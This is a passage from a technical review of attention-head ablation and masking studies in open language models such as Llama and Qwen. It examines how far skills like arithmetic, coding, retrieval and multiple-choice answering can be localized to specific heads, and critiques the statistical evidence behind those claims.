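The regression's estimates can be very noisy. The search for the mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B used 100 runs with 2% of the heads off, so each run lacked about 20 heads and each head was off in only about two runs. Ablating either of two universal heads alone reduces this model's mathematics score almost to zero, so about four of the 100 runs would collapse for that reason. Ablating the 80 or so other heads that were off in those runs would then look harmful too, and most of those heads were off in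 only one other run that could show otherwise.

The figure of 100 to 200 also excludes the runs needed to choose settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 runs, each with three different fractions of heads turned off, and keeping the setting that finds the heads whose removal does the most damage. Testing every combination from scratch takes 1,800 evaluations, fewer than the greedy search but more than the single round.

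On the mathematics test, the quick search did about as well as a single round. Removing the five heads it chose lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 48.4 points, compared with 47.9 for the single round and 55.4 for the full greedy search. The gap between the quick and greedy searches was wider on rhyming, where the drops were 34.5 and 59.3 points. Greedy search remeasures every head after each removal, so it can find heads that matter only after another has been removed.

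### What the top five heads cost

The table gives the drop in percentage points after ablating the top five heads for each skill, with the standard deviation over three random seeds. The number in brackets is the drop in average score on four general benchmarks (HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC-Challenge and MMLU).

| Model | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Code (MBPP) | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 ± 6.8 (1.0) | 11.7 ± 3.8 (0.7) | 80.0 ± 6.0 (0.5) | 18.3 ± 4.5 (2.7) |
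| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 ± 6.5 (1.3) | 10.4 ± 5.9 (1.0) | 36.0 ± 16.0 (1.2) | 20.1 ± 16.3 (0.7) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 ± 6.9 (1.0) | 6.9 ± 1.1 (1.2) | 73.0 ± 25.0 (1.5) | 32.7 ± 7.7 (0.5) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.3 ± 4.7 (0.2) | 36.0 ± 0.0 (2.2) | 32.6 ± 30.2 (1.4) | 30.1 ± 10.7 (2.6) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 ± 4.4 (1.0) | 34.9 ± 4.1 (3.7) | 61.2 ± 29.7 (0.3) | 27.7 ± 10.3 (3.6) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.7 ± 9.2 (0.7) | 49.0 ± 4.3 (1.8) | 21.8 ± 7.2 (0.1) | 17.4 ± 1.3 (0.6) |

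Ablating the mathematics heads lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 78.5% to 37.8% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that the models solve by writing out their working. Ablating five random heads in the same model lowered its GSM8K score by about 6 points on average, with a spread as large as that average, and its score on the general benchmarks by 1.1 points. Ablating the mathematics heads did no more harm to the general benchmarks than ablating random ones. The comparison covers only this model and leaves out swearing and rhyming.

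On MBPP, which asks for short Python programs, ablation lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by only a fifth, but Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 36.0% to zero and the two smaller Qwen models ended below 5%.

The swearing results vary so much between seeds that the averages mean little for some models. Bair and colleagues wrote 12 prompts, such as requests for lists of words to filter out of a website, and used six of them in the search. They counted the profanities in the answers as a share of the intact model's, so a model that declines gets the same score as one that can no longer produce the words. In Llama 3.1 8B, L11H2 appeared in every version of the search, and ablating the top-ranked head alone cut the count by 82%. That head might have more to do with whether the model complies than with swearing.

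Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localize skills more strongly. In the Llama family, the number of points lost on code does grow with each step up in size. In mathematics, the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost far fewer points than the 3-billion and 8-billion ones, which lost about the same number. But the larger models start from higher scores. As a share of the intact score, the Llamas lost 69%, 62% and 52% in mathematics, from smallest to largest, and between 20 and 23% on code. The Qwen models lost 50%, 73% and 51% in mathematics, in the same order. Five heads are also twice as large a fraction of the smallest Llama's 512 heads as of the largest one's 1,024, which makes the comparison harder to interpret as evidence for or against the conclusion.

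Ablating heads found with one test of a skill also lowers scores on other tests of that skill, at least in the larger Llama models. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating heads found on GSM8K lowered the score on Arithmetic, a set of plain sums, by 60.2 points, and ablating heads found on Arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points. Ablating heads found on MBPP lowered the score on HumanEval, a second programming test, by 15.9 points. The effect disappears between the two mathematics tests in the 1-billion-parameter model. Ablating the heads that took its GSM8K score from 32.9% to 10.1% lowered its Arithmetic score only from 51.7% to 49.7%, so they seem to contribute something other than addition to solving word problems.

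### Mathematics or fetching the numbers

Ablating just two heads in Llama 3.1 8B, L16H21 and L15H13, lowered its GSM8K score by 35 points. Bair and colleagues compared four search methods, two greedy and two based on compressed sensing, and all four ranked both heads in their top five.

Circuit work, which traces how the parts of a model pass information to one another, had already identified these heads. According to Bair and colleagues, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second. *All for One* (2025) found that L15H13 also attends to the second number in sums of the form A+B+C in Llama-3-8B, the previous version of the model. In that model, blocking the last token from attending to earlier ones in layer 15 alone greatly reduced performance on every arithmetic task in the study, and doing the same in layer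 16 hurt performance on all but two.

The heads that read the numbers in an arithmetic problem don't necessarily do the calculation. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* attributes much of it to the feed-forward networks, where individual neurons follow rough rules. One neuron in layer 30, for instance, favours results between 4 and 6 and results that match a certain pattern of digits. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) describes the same arrangement. The key heads it identifies attend almost entirely to the numbers or the operators, and information about the numbers increases sharply in the feed-forward input at the layers that contain those heads.

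So the ablation may have left the model able to add but without access to the numbers at one point in its layers. The model might still get them by another route after a little further training, or when the prompt lays out the sum differently, and the skill would then return. If the heads fetch numbers in general, ablating them should also impair other uses of numbers, such as comparing two dates or reading a figure out of a table. A simple check would be to ask the ablated model to repeat the second number in a sum, but Bair and colleagues report no test of this kind.

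Word problems add another step, because the model has to copy its result out of the written working. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) studies this step in small models by ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the correct answer in the working, then ablating the top five. A Llama model still got 79 of 100 problems right after the ablation. It never copied a wrong number word for word in its 21 errors, and in 14 of them it gave two or three times the right answer. The paper attributes the errors to faulty recalculation after the loss of copying, not to a general deficit in arithmetic. The sample of errors is small, but it fits the view that a mathematics score depends on heads that move numbers around.

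*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed whole layers one at a time and found that Llama often failed at elementary sums after losing a mid-depth layer. The same loss appeared in a test on 200 arithmetic problems that required no written working. L15H13 and L16H21 are in the middle of their 32-layer model too, but a layer also contains a feed-forward network, so this result can't separate fetching from calculating.

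### Universal heads

The search kept returning a few universal heads whatever the skill. Bair and colleagues filter them out of the results above and study them separately. Each of the three Llama models has three or four, and two of the Qwen models have one each. All of these heads are in the first two layers, usually among the last heads of the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating L1H29 alone lowered the model's score by 81.3 points in mathematics, 63.4 in code and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. The intact model scores 71.7% on the general benchmarks and guessing would score about 31% on average, so ablating that one head removed more than 90% of the model's margin over guessing.

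With L1H29 off, the model's failures look different from wrong answers. The model repeated a single sentence of its working on GSM8K, wrote the same function for testing prime numbers regardless of the MBPP task, and produced strings of backticks on HumanEval.

Even so, calling these heads "universal" overstates what they do. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B with one head turned off at a time. The swearing scores are relative to the intact model.

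| Head off | GSM8K | HumanEval | HellaSwag | MMLU | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 68.3% | 79.3% | 68.0% | 100% | 65.5% |
| L0H31 | 69.4% | 0% | 46.9% | 63.6% | 87.5% | 64.6% |
| L1H29 | 1.2% | 0% | 30.0% | 23.2% | 99.8% | 66.3% |
| L1H31 | 1.3% | 0% | 31.5% | 67.8% | 83.3% | 66.3% |

Without L1H29, the model can't do arithmetic or write programs, but it rhymes and swears as well as before. Removing L1H31 eliminates its ability in mathematics and programming without lowering its MMLU score. Removing each head damages a different range of tasks, which is wide but doesn't cover everything. L0H31 attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of every text, and Bair and colleagues suggest that it may help establish the attention to this marker that is common among later heads. They don't offer an explanation for the two heads in layer 1.

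Bair and colleagues point out that their search finds skill-specific heads even though it never looks for heads that affect only one skill. But they remove the universal heads before reporting, so some of the specificity comes from that step. Anyone who ran the search on a new model with a single benchmark could not recognise the universal heads, because identifying them requires comparing the results for several skills.

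Shared keys and values are also a problem for permanent pruning. Every version of the search ranked L0H29 as the top rhyming head in Llama 3.1 8B, but it shares its keys and values with L0H28, L0H30 and L0H31. Cutting that whole group out of the weights to stop the model rhyming would also remove L0H31, which would reduce the model's HumanEval score to zero.

### Heads for a question format

Bair and colleagues also searched for heads behind hazardous knowledge, which they measured with WMDP, multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons or attacking computers. They found that this knowledge was hardly localized in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the top five heads lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on biology (from 72.5%), 3.2 on chemistry and 2.6 on cybersecurity, and the greedy search did not produce large drops either.

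The smaller models seemed at first to behave differently. In Llama 3.2 3B, ablating L0H14 alone lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 23.4% on the biology questions, from 45.1% to 24.8% on chemistry and from 40.7% to 25.6% on cybersecurity, all close to the 25% expected from guessing. Taken alone, these results would suggest that ablating one head completely removes the hazardous knowledge.

The MMLU score fell from 60.4% to 23.7% in the same run, while mathematics, code and rhyming moved by at most about two points. This shows that the head supports answering questions in a particular format, whatever their subject. Pruning L0H16 in the same model had nearly the same effect, as did pruning L0H22 in the 1-billion-parameter model. The format is narrower than multiple choice in general, because ARC-Challenge, which also has multiple-choice science questions, did not fall at all. The difference may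 be that MMLU and WMDP both ask for a letter from a printed list of options while ARC-Challenge scores the text of each answer, but Bair and colleagues say only that MMLU and WMDP have a very similar structure.

It is unclear whether the 3-billion-parameter model retains the biology knowledge. Asking the same questions in free-form would settle this, since a model that can't pick the correct letter might still be able to explain the answer, and WMDP alone would not detect that.

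### How stable the lists are

Bair and colleagues compared their search with the single greedy round, taking the greedy round's ranking as correct. With 100 runs, the search found on average 1 of the top 2 mathematics heads, 1.7 of the top 5 and 2 of the top 10. With 300 runs, the averages were 1.3, 2.7 and 2.7.

| Runs | Share of greedy top 2 found | Share of top 5 | Share of top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
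| 100 | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 200 | 67% | 40% | 27% |
| 300 | 67% | 53% | 27% |

They attribute the low figures to the structure of the skill, in which only two heads matter much and the others are ranked almost arbitrarily. The published lists fit this explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the lists from the four search methods share two heads for mathematics and one each for code (L24H31), swearing and rhyming, but none for WMDP biology and chemistry. It is safer to say that each skill depends heavily on one or two identifiable heads than that it has a set of five.

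The size of the drop varies too. With 300 runs, removing the five mathematics heads lowered the score by 52.4 points in one experiment and 41.1 in another. The lower figure comes from a comparison with ProxySPEX, a method that also estimates how heads interact. ProxySPEX used 500 runs to search 96 heads in three middle layers, and removing the five heads it found lowered the score by 41.9 points. If strong interactions were hiding important heads, ProxySPEX should have found a set whose removal caused a larger drop, at least in those layers.

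The lists also need to be checked on new questions, because a search that keeps the heads whose removal does the most damage on 100 questions will partly fit those questions. Bair and colleagues report their final scores on the full datasets. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, used a stricter test in a related search for heads whose removal raises the score. They chose up to three heads using one set of questions, then scored that choice on questions not used in the search. The largest gain was in SmolLM3, a small open model, whose arithmetic score rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. Because such heads exist, the coefficients in Bair's regression can be positive or negative, and a random set of heads can include some whose removal helps.

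### What the general benchmarks would miss

The claim that the removals are selective depends on the four general benchmarks. All four are multiple-choice, and none requires the model to calculate, write a program or compose a paragraph. The evidence on universal heads can be used to test how much damage these benchmarks can detect.

General benchmarks often detect the loss of a universal head. Removing L1H29, for example, lowered the score by 38 points. But in Qwen 2.5 14B, removing the universal head L0H27 lowered scores by 44.5 points in code, 19.7 in mathematics and only 1.9 on the general benchmarks. Removing the same model's five code heads had a similar effect on code and general ability, reducing scores by 36.0 points on MBPP and 2.2 on the general benchmarks. L0H27 is classed as universal because removing it also affects mathematics, but the detailed results don't report mathematics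 scores without the code heads. They also don't report code, swearing or rhyming scores without the mathematics heads for any of the six models.

Some benchmarks also fell much more than the general average. Ablating the code heads in Qwen 2.5 7B lowered the average by 3.7 points, but HellaSwag fell from 80.4% to 71.3% and BoolQ from 86.3% to 82.4%, while ARC-Challenge and MMLU barely changed. Ablating the rhyming heads lowered HellaSwag slightly more. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick a likely continuation, so the drop may reflect some loss of ordinary language ability, which is unexpected from removing code heads.

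Results can also differ between tests that ask the model to write. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* removed single layers and found that scores on GSM8K and a version of HumanEval collapsed at specific layers, while news summaries held up except where the text became incoherent. A model can therefore summarize well and fail at arithmetic, and the reverse is also possible. The best evidence of selectivity would come from testing every set of heads on every skill. Bair and colleagues had all the head sets and skill tests needed to do this.

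The evidence is still reasonably strong for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B. The loss is large and appears on two datasets, removing random heads doesn't reproduce it, and mean ablation gives a similar drop (36.3 points). The heads are necessary for the skill but not sufficient, since the model did poorly in a preliminary test in which Bair and colleagues kept those heads and switched off most others.

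### Retrieval heads

Fetching information from the prompt has its own line of research, which began with Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asked the model a question that only the sentence answers. Their retrieval score counts how often a head copies from the needle. A head copies a token when its largest attention weight falls on a token in the needle and the model is at that moment producing the same token. With $g_h$ the set of needle tokens that head $h$ copies and $k$ the needle,

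$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. They averaged this over roughly 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. In every model, between 3 and 6% of the heads scored above 0.1, and 45 to 73% scored zero.

Masking the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. With only the strongest heads masked, models returned just part of the needle. With more masked, they gave made-up answers in fluent English. This fluency suggests that the masking was selective, impairing retrieval but leaving the models able to write.

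Wu and colleagues then tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on MMLU, GSM8K and MuSiQue (questions that combine facts from several paragraphs), once with written reasoning and once with the answer alone. Masking retrieval heads badly hurt the answers with reasoning and hardly changed the others. They presume that a direct answer comes from knowledge stored in the feed-forward networks. For GSM8K, the reason may instead be that a model of this size scores so low on word problems without written reasoning that its score has little room to fall. Either way, the result matters for the mathematics heads, because written reasoning requires looking back at the question and at earlier steps, so a GSM8K score will fall if retrieval breaks, even if arithmetic is unaffected.

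### Fifty heads in Qwen3-8B

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that Wu's score finds only heads that copy and paste, and may miss those that help a model paraphrase or reason over a text. Suppose a text says that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question is who lives in France. A head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and pushes the model towards "Yuki" could help it answer, but would score zero because it doesn't copy the text it attends to.

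Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, published in July, score a head by what it writes instead. When the model produces the answer token $y$ at position $i$, the contribution of an earlier token $j$ through one head is

$$\phi_j = u_y \cdot \left(A_{ij}\, W_O v_j\right)$$

where $u_y$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of $y$. The head's own score is its total contribution from the needle, minus its contribution from an equal length of the surrounding text:

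$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

with $n$ tokens in the needle and $N$ in the whole text, averaged over all the answer tokens. The subtraction removes heads that would favour the answer wherever they looked.

They ablated the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B and tested it on 800 questions from NoLiMa, a benchmark of needles that the model has to understand, in texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. ROUGE-L, the share of the right answer's words that the model reproduces in order, came out as follows:

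| Heads off in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Random heads, in any number up to 50 | 0.358 to 0.402 |
| Top 50 by Wu's score | 0.292 |
| Top 50 by the new score, using attention only | 0.148 |
| Top 50 by the new score | 0.000 |

In tests on six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, pruning by the new score brought five close to zero, but Qwen3-32B kept 0.077. The attention-only version did more damage in Gemma-3-27B, so the improvement isn't uniform.

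The test seems circular because it removes heads chosen for pushing towards the right answer and then finds that the right answer disappears. Gema and colleagues therefore ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which also push strongly towards the right answer but use text outside the needle. Performance stayed near the baseline, so the damage depends on where the heads get their information.

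Unlike the usual mean ablation, theirs replaces each chosen head's query with its average over 50 calibration texts and leaves its values and output matrix unchanged. The head still writes a vector, but its query can no longer direct attention according to the input.

To test whether the heads serve only retrieval, Gema and colleagues gave the ablated models questions that need no long text, which were matching cities to countries, 100 popular questions from a trivia set, and sums such as 47 + 23. Their dissociation score is the relative drop in retrieval minus the relative drop in the average of the three controls, so it equals 1 when retrieval is gone and the controls are untouched. Heads selected by the new score reached the highest peak dissociation in all six models, and the researchers report that factual recall and arithmetic stayed near the baseline. They show the control results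 only in a bar chart, without giving figures in the text, and they pool the three tests, so a modest loss on one would be hard to see.

Arithmetic survives the ablation even though a sum requires the model to fetch two numbers from the prompt. Taken with Bair's results, this suggests that fetching a number from a few tokens back uses different heads than finding a sentence thousands of tokens back, although the two studies used different models. Retrieval, like mathematics, is thus more than one skill. The 50 heads contribute to literal copying as well as inference, since the same ablation also hurt the original needle test in five of the six models, though less.

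Turning off the heads also lowers scores on tests that weren't used to choose them. With the 50 heads off, Qwen3-8B fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where the model must follow an object from room to room through a long story. Turning off random heads changed the score by at most 0.05 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1, however, turning off the heads chosen by Wu's older score hurt MuSiQue results more than turning off the new ones.

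The tests whose scores fell all use texts of thousands of tokens, but the controls are all single short questions, so this design can't distinguish a retrieval head from a head that helps the model handle long inputs of any kind. The score of exactly zero is also ambiguous. A model that always replies that the text doesn't mention the answer would score zero, and so would a model whose output becomes nonsense after a few thousand tokens. Giving the ablated model a task that a long text makes no harder, such as an ordinary sum at the end of the text, would distinguish these cases.

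## Learned masks: which heads are enough, and which get in the way

The searches for arithmetic and retrieval heads switch off a few heads and record what fails. They can miss a useful head if another head does the same work. Finding such heads requires the keep-only test, which switches off everything except a chosen set of heads and checks whether the skill survives.

### Necessary heads and sufficient sets

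A head is necessary for a skill if the model loses the skill when only that head is turned off. A set of heads is sufficient if the model keeps the skill when all other heads are turned off. In a hypothetical model, three heads matter for adding two numbers. Head C brings the first number to the last position, and heads A and B each bring the second.

| Invented example | Sums answered correctly |
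|---|---|
| All heads on | 80% |
| A off | 80% |
| B off | 80% |
| C off | 2% |
| A and B off | 2% |
| Only A and C on | 80% |
| Only B and C on | 80% |

Switching heads off one at a time would identify only C, while the keep-only test finds two sufficient sets, {A, C} and {B, C}. C is necessary but not sufficient on its own, and A belongs to a sufficient set without being necessary. Likewise, the mathematics heads that Bair and colleagues found are necessary but not sufficient. Their search would also tend to miss a pair like A and B. Each run switches off 1 to 5% of the heads at random, so even at 5%, both heads in a particular pair are switched off in only one run in 400.

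To stop this model adding, an experimenter has to remove C, or both A and B. More generally, a removal $R$ ends a skill only if it takes at least one head from every sufficient set $S$:

$$R \cap S \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every sufficient set } S$$

### Training gates on a frozen model

A model with 1,024 heads has $2^{1024}$ possible sets of heads, too many to test them all. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient descent to search for good ones. It multiplies each head's output by a gate $G_{\ell,h}$ between 0 and 1 and trains only the gates, on text from one task. Voita and colleagues (2019) used similar gates but kept training the model's weights too. Because *Causal Head Gating* freezes the weights, its gates can only select from what the model already computes.

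The training objective has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

The first part is small when the gated model gives the right text $y$ a high probability. The second nudges every gate open if $\lambda$ is positive and shut if it is negative. The inverse sigmoid $\sigma^{-1}$ turns a gate value into an unbounded number, which Nam and colleagues clip to keep the nudge weak. Without the nudge, an open gate would be ambiguous, since training would not move the gate of a head that makes no difference.

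Nam and colleagues first train the gates with $\lambda = 0$. From that starting point they train them again, once with the nudge towards open, which gives $G^+$, and once with the nudge towards shut, which gives $G^-$. Comparing the two values sorts the heads into three roles:

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Invented gate values and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ | 0.99 and 0.96, score 0.96 |
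| Interfering | low | low | $1 - G^+$ | 0.04 and 0.02, score 0.96 |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+(1 - G^-)$ | 0.98 and 0.03, score 0.95 |

The gates in $G^-$ act as a soft keep-only test. Training pushes these gates to close, so the heads whose gates stay open should be roughly a sufficient set. A gate can also settle partway, and the usual cut-off of 0.5 is a convention.

As a check, Nam and colleagues started from $G^+$ and forced heads fully open or shut in order of their scores. Shutting facilitating heads lowered the probability of the right text, shutting irrelevant heads left it about the same, and shutting interfering heads raised it until all of them were shut. They also compared their scores with an established method of finding heads. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the function-vector heads for six word tasks had much higher facilitation scores than the other heads.

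### Several sets for one task

Nam and colleagues trained gates on four Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks in syntax, common sense, and mathematics with written working. In syntax and common sense, about 64% of the heads were irrelevant and about a quarter were facilitating, while in mathematics 53% were facilitating. These shares varied little between the models.

That is a lot of heads compared with the five whose removal halves Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score. The two counts measure different things, because Bair's search looks for heads whose removal causes a large loss, whereas a gate stays open if the harm from closing it even slightly outweighs the nudge to close it. Solving maths problems with written working also requires the model to understand English, keep track of several steps and format equations.

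Each training run used one of ten random seeds, and the roles changed a good deal from seed to seed although the model was the same. The ranges below cover the four models:

| Task | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in all ten runs | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% | 0–0.2% | 51–59% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% | 0–0.6% | 22–56% |
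| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% | 0.1–1.3% | 14–47% |

Between 68 and 73% of heads were facilitating in at least one of the ten runs. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 700 of the 1,024 heads were facilitating at least once, and about 14 were facilitating every time. If a fixed quarter of the heads did the syntax task, both facilitating columns would show about 25%. If a new random quarter were facilitating in each run, about 95% of heads would be facilitating at least once and almost none in all ten. The measured 68 to 73% is closer to the random case.

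Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several sufficient sets of heads with little overlap, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. In the invented adding model, for example, the pressure to shut gates closes either A or B, depending on the random start, so A is classed as facilitating in some runs and irrelevant in others. A head can also switch between helping and harming. A head that damps another's overly strong signal is useful while the other is on but may only add noise when the other is off.

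Some of the variation is probably noise, since a head that helps very slightly could end up open or shut by chance without belonging to a distinct alternative set. A more direct test for alternative sets would take two masks with little overlap and measure the accuracy each set of heads achieves with all other heads completely shut. The evidence suggests a more stable core for mathematics, where 18 to 38% of the heads were facilitating in every run.

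### Examples and instructions

A prompt can convey a task by giving examples or by stating it in words. To find out whether the same heads handle both, Nam and colleagues trained one mask to keep the model good at one form of prompt and make it bad at the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}(G) = \mathcal{L}(G; \text{prompts to retain}) - \mathcal{L}(G; \text{prompts to forget})$$

The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the six word tasks, such as giving a country's capital or a noun's plural. Each prompt had two versions, one with ten worked examples and one with a written instruction and a single example. The mask was trained on five tasks and tested on the sixth, so a mask that only blocked the answers to its training tasks would fail the test.

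When the mask was trained to forget the examples, accuracy with examples on the held-out task fell to zero, while accuracy with instructions usually stayed well above zero. Training it the other way round had the mirror-image effect. The clearest figures are for plurals:

| Mask tested on plurals | Ten examples in the prompt | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 98% | 98% |
| Retain examples, forget instructions | 92% | 0% |
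| Retain instructions, forget examples | 0% | 21% |

The last row shows a poor separation, because the mask meant to spare the ability to follow instructions removed most of it too. On three of the six tasks, the model still performed well from instructions after it lost the ability to work from examples, and on four it still performed well from examples after it lost the ability to follow instructions. Only translation into French and the past tense held up in both cases. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the separation depends on the task, and suggest that the heads that carry out a task may partly overlap with those that identify it.

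The prompts with examples all used the same question-and-answer layout, so a mask that broke the model's handling of that layout would produce the same result as one that stopped it inferring tasks from examples. Testing the mask on examples laid out differently would distinguish the two. The experiment also covers only short word tasks, so it doesn't measure what else the masks damage.

### Getting a task without asking for it

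In *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction with a mask over the attention heads. With certain heads switched off and its weights unchanged, a model performs a particular task when given only the input. They describe the groups of interdependent heads behind each task as "functional pathways", and report that switching off heads outside a pathway can improve the result.

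The released code supports Llama, Phi-3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models. A Chinese-language walkthrough of the code, *【论文复现】Heads Up*, runs it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each training example contains only an input and the desired output, such as an English sentence and its Chinese translation, or a word and its opposite. Each head has a gate controlled by one trainable number, which is initialized so that the gate is about 98% likely to be open. During training, random noise and a threshold convert that number to on or off. The finished mask uses the threshold without the noise.

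The walkthrough sets the weight of the penalty for open heads to zero, so training shuts a head mainly when that makes the desired output more likely. Masks trained this way don't identify the smallest set of heads that can translate, and the share of heads they leave open is a poor guide to how many translation requires.

The result also has two possible explanations. A chat model normally replies to a bare English sentence, so turning off the heads that lead to a reply might be enough to make it translate instead. The translating heads would then be among the many still on. Or the mask may keep a real translation pathway and turn off everything unrelated. A keep-only test with a heavy penalty on heads left on could distinguish these explanations.

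Either way, the mask supplies information that the prompt lacks. Training it takes thousands of examples of the task, and the pattern of open heads then acts as a stored instruction. *AHAMask* (2025) applies the same idea to models that take sound as input, where rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can give very different results. It trains one on/off switch per head, a few thousand for models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, and the masks match or beat written instructions.

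A much smaller intervention can also trigger translation. *Translation Heads*, a 2026 study of three model families and 20 translation directions, found separate small sets of heads for choosing the output language and for preserving the meaning. Adding suitable vectors at about 1% of the heads made the models translate without an instruction. Because the other 99% were still running, this doesn't show that the 1% can perform the task alone.

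### Heads whose removal raises a score

Nam's interfering heads suggest that deleting a head can improve a model at a task, and two other studies looked for such heads. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* switched off each head in four layers of four models, one at a time, and tested each version on 500 competition mathematics problems. The most striking result came from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for mathematics, whose score on counting and probability rose by 16% without head 0 of layer 15.

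The study chose the best head for each subject and layer using the same questions it used to measure the gain, so some of the reported gain is luck. Suppose that switching off a head has no real effect but changes the outcome on one question in five, with gains and losses equally likely. The seven subjects average about 70 questions each, so the change in score would vary by about five points from head to head, and the best of 32 heads would show a gain of about 11 points by chance. Positive gains in every model are therefore almost guaranteed, even if switching off heads has no real effect.

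The same paper then trains a system that picks which heads to switch off for each new question. The system generates $N$ answers, each with a different head off, and a question counts as solved if any of them is right. This beat ordinary random sampling on questions outside the training set. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pruning, because the pruned models always gave their most likely answer while the intact model sampled at random. Since one right answer is enough, the score also depends on how varied the answers are, not only on skill.

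Nguyen and colleagues avoided this selection problem by measuring their gains on fresh questions. To choose the heads, they tested each one alone, kept the ten best and tried all 175 combinations of up to three of those. The gains in percentage points were:

| Model | Arithmetic | Code (MBPP) | HellaSwag | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 13.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
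| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.3 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

All twelve changes are positive, which would be very unlikely if removing the heads did nothing. Most are small, though, with nine below three points, and the two smallest gains on code are only eight and nine extra programs out of 500. The exceptional gain of 13.1 points came from SmolLM3 with its step-by-step reasoning mode switched off, and the study doesn't establish what the removed heads did. Nguyen and colleagues also caution that they haven't properly tested whether a different sample of questions would lead to the same heads.

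### What the gains cost

Nguyen and colleagues measured the cost to other skills only in a small mathematical model. It has three heads and learns two tasks together. Task A should ignore a certain input, and task B should multiply it by $a$. The model can't tell which task it is facing, so it has to use one multiplier $w$ for both, and its errors are

$$R_A = w^2, \qquad R_B = (w - a)^2$$

once it has learned everything else. Training settles on the compromise $w = a/2$, which leaves both tasks with an error of $a^2/4$. Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent from small random weights concentrates each input in a single head, and that the disputed input ends up in a head of its own with probability 4/9. Removing that head sets $w$ to zero. With $a = 2$, the error on task A falls from 1 to 0 and the error on task B rises from 1 to 4.

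In this model the loss on one task is three times the gain on the other. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that language models gain for the same reason. But Bair and colleagues did measure other skills, and they found that removing the question-format head L0H14 from Llama 3.2 3B lowered its MMLU score to about chance but raised its arithmetic score by 2.2 points. A search based only on arithmetic scores would have counted the removal as an improvement.

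Switching off heads can also improve accuracy with little loss elsewhere. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how a sentence in the prompt can pull a model away from the answer it would otherwise give. With such a sentence present, switching off one shared group of heads raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7.9 points in five of six models. Without the sentence, accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average, mostly in models without instruction training. Choosing heads separately for each kind of fact nearly eliminated the pull but lowered accuracy more. Switching off random heads left the pull unchanged, so the effect is specific to the chosen heads. However, both accuracy figures come from factual questions, so they don't measure damage to other skills such as arithmetic.

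### Closing one set of heads may not end a skill

If several sets of heads can each support syntax in Llama 3.1 8B, deleting one set leaves the others. The best targets would be the roughly 14 heads that were facilitating in all ten runs, because they are the most likely to belong to every sufficient set. But another run might produce a sufficient set without some of them.

Mathematics looks easier to damage but harder to remove cleanly. In the same model, about 260 heads were facilitating in all ten runs, so pruning can disrupt the skill at many points, but many of these heads are presumably used for reading and writing too.

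The rule about removing a head from every sufficient set assumes that switching on extra heads never harms a skill. If extra heads do interfere, a model can fail a test while it still contains a sufficient set, and switching off more heads could restore the skill. A score near zero after an ablation therefore doesn't prove that the remaining heads can't do the task.

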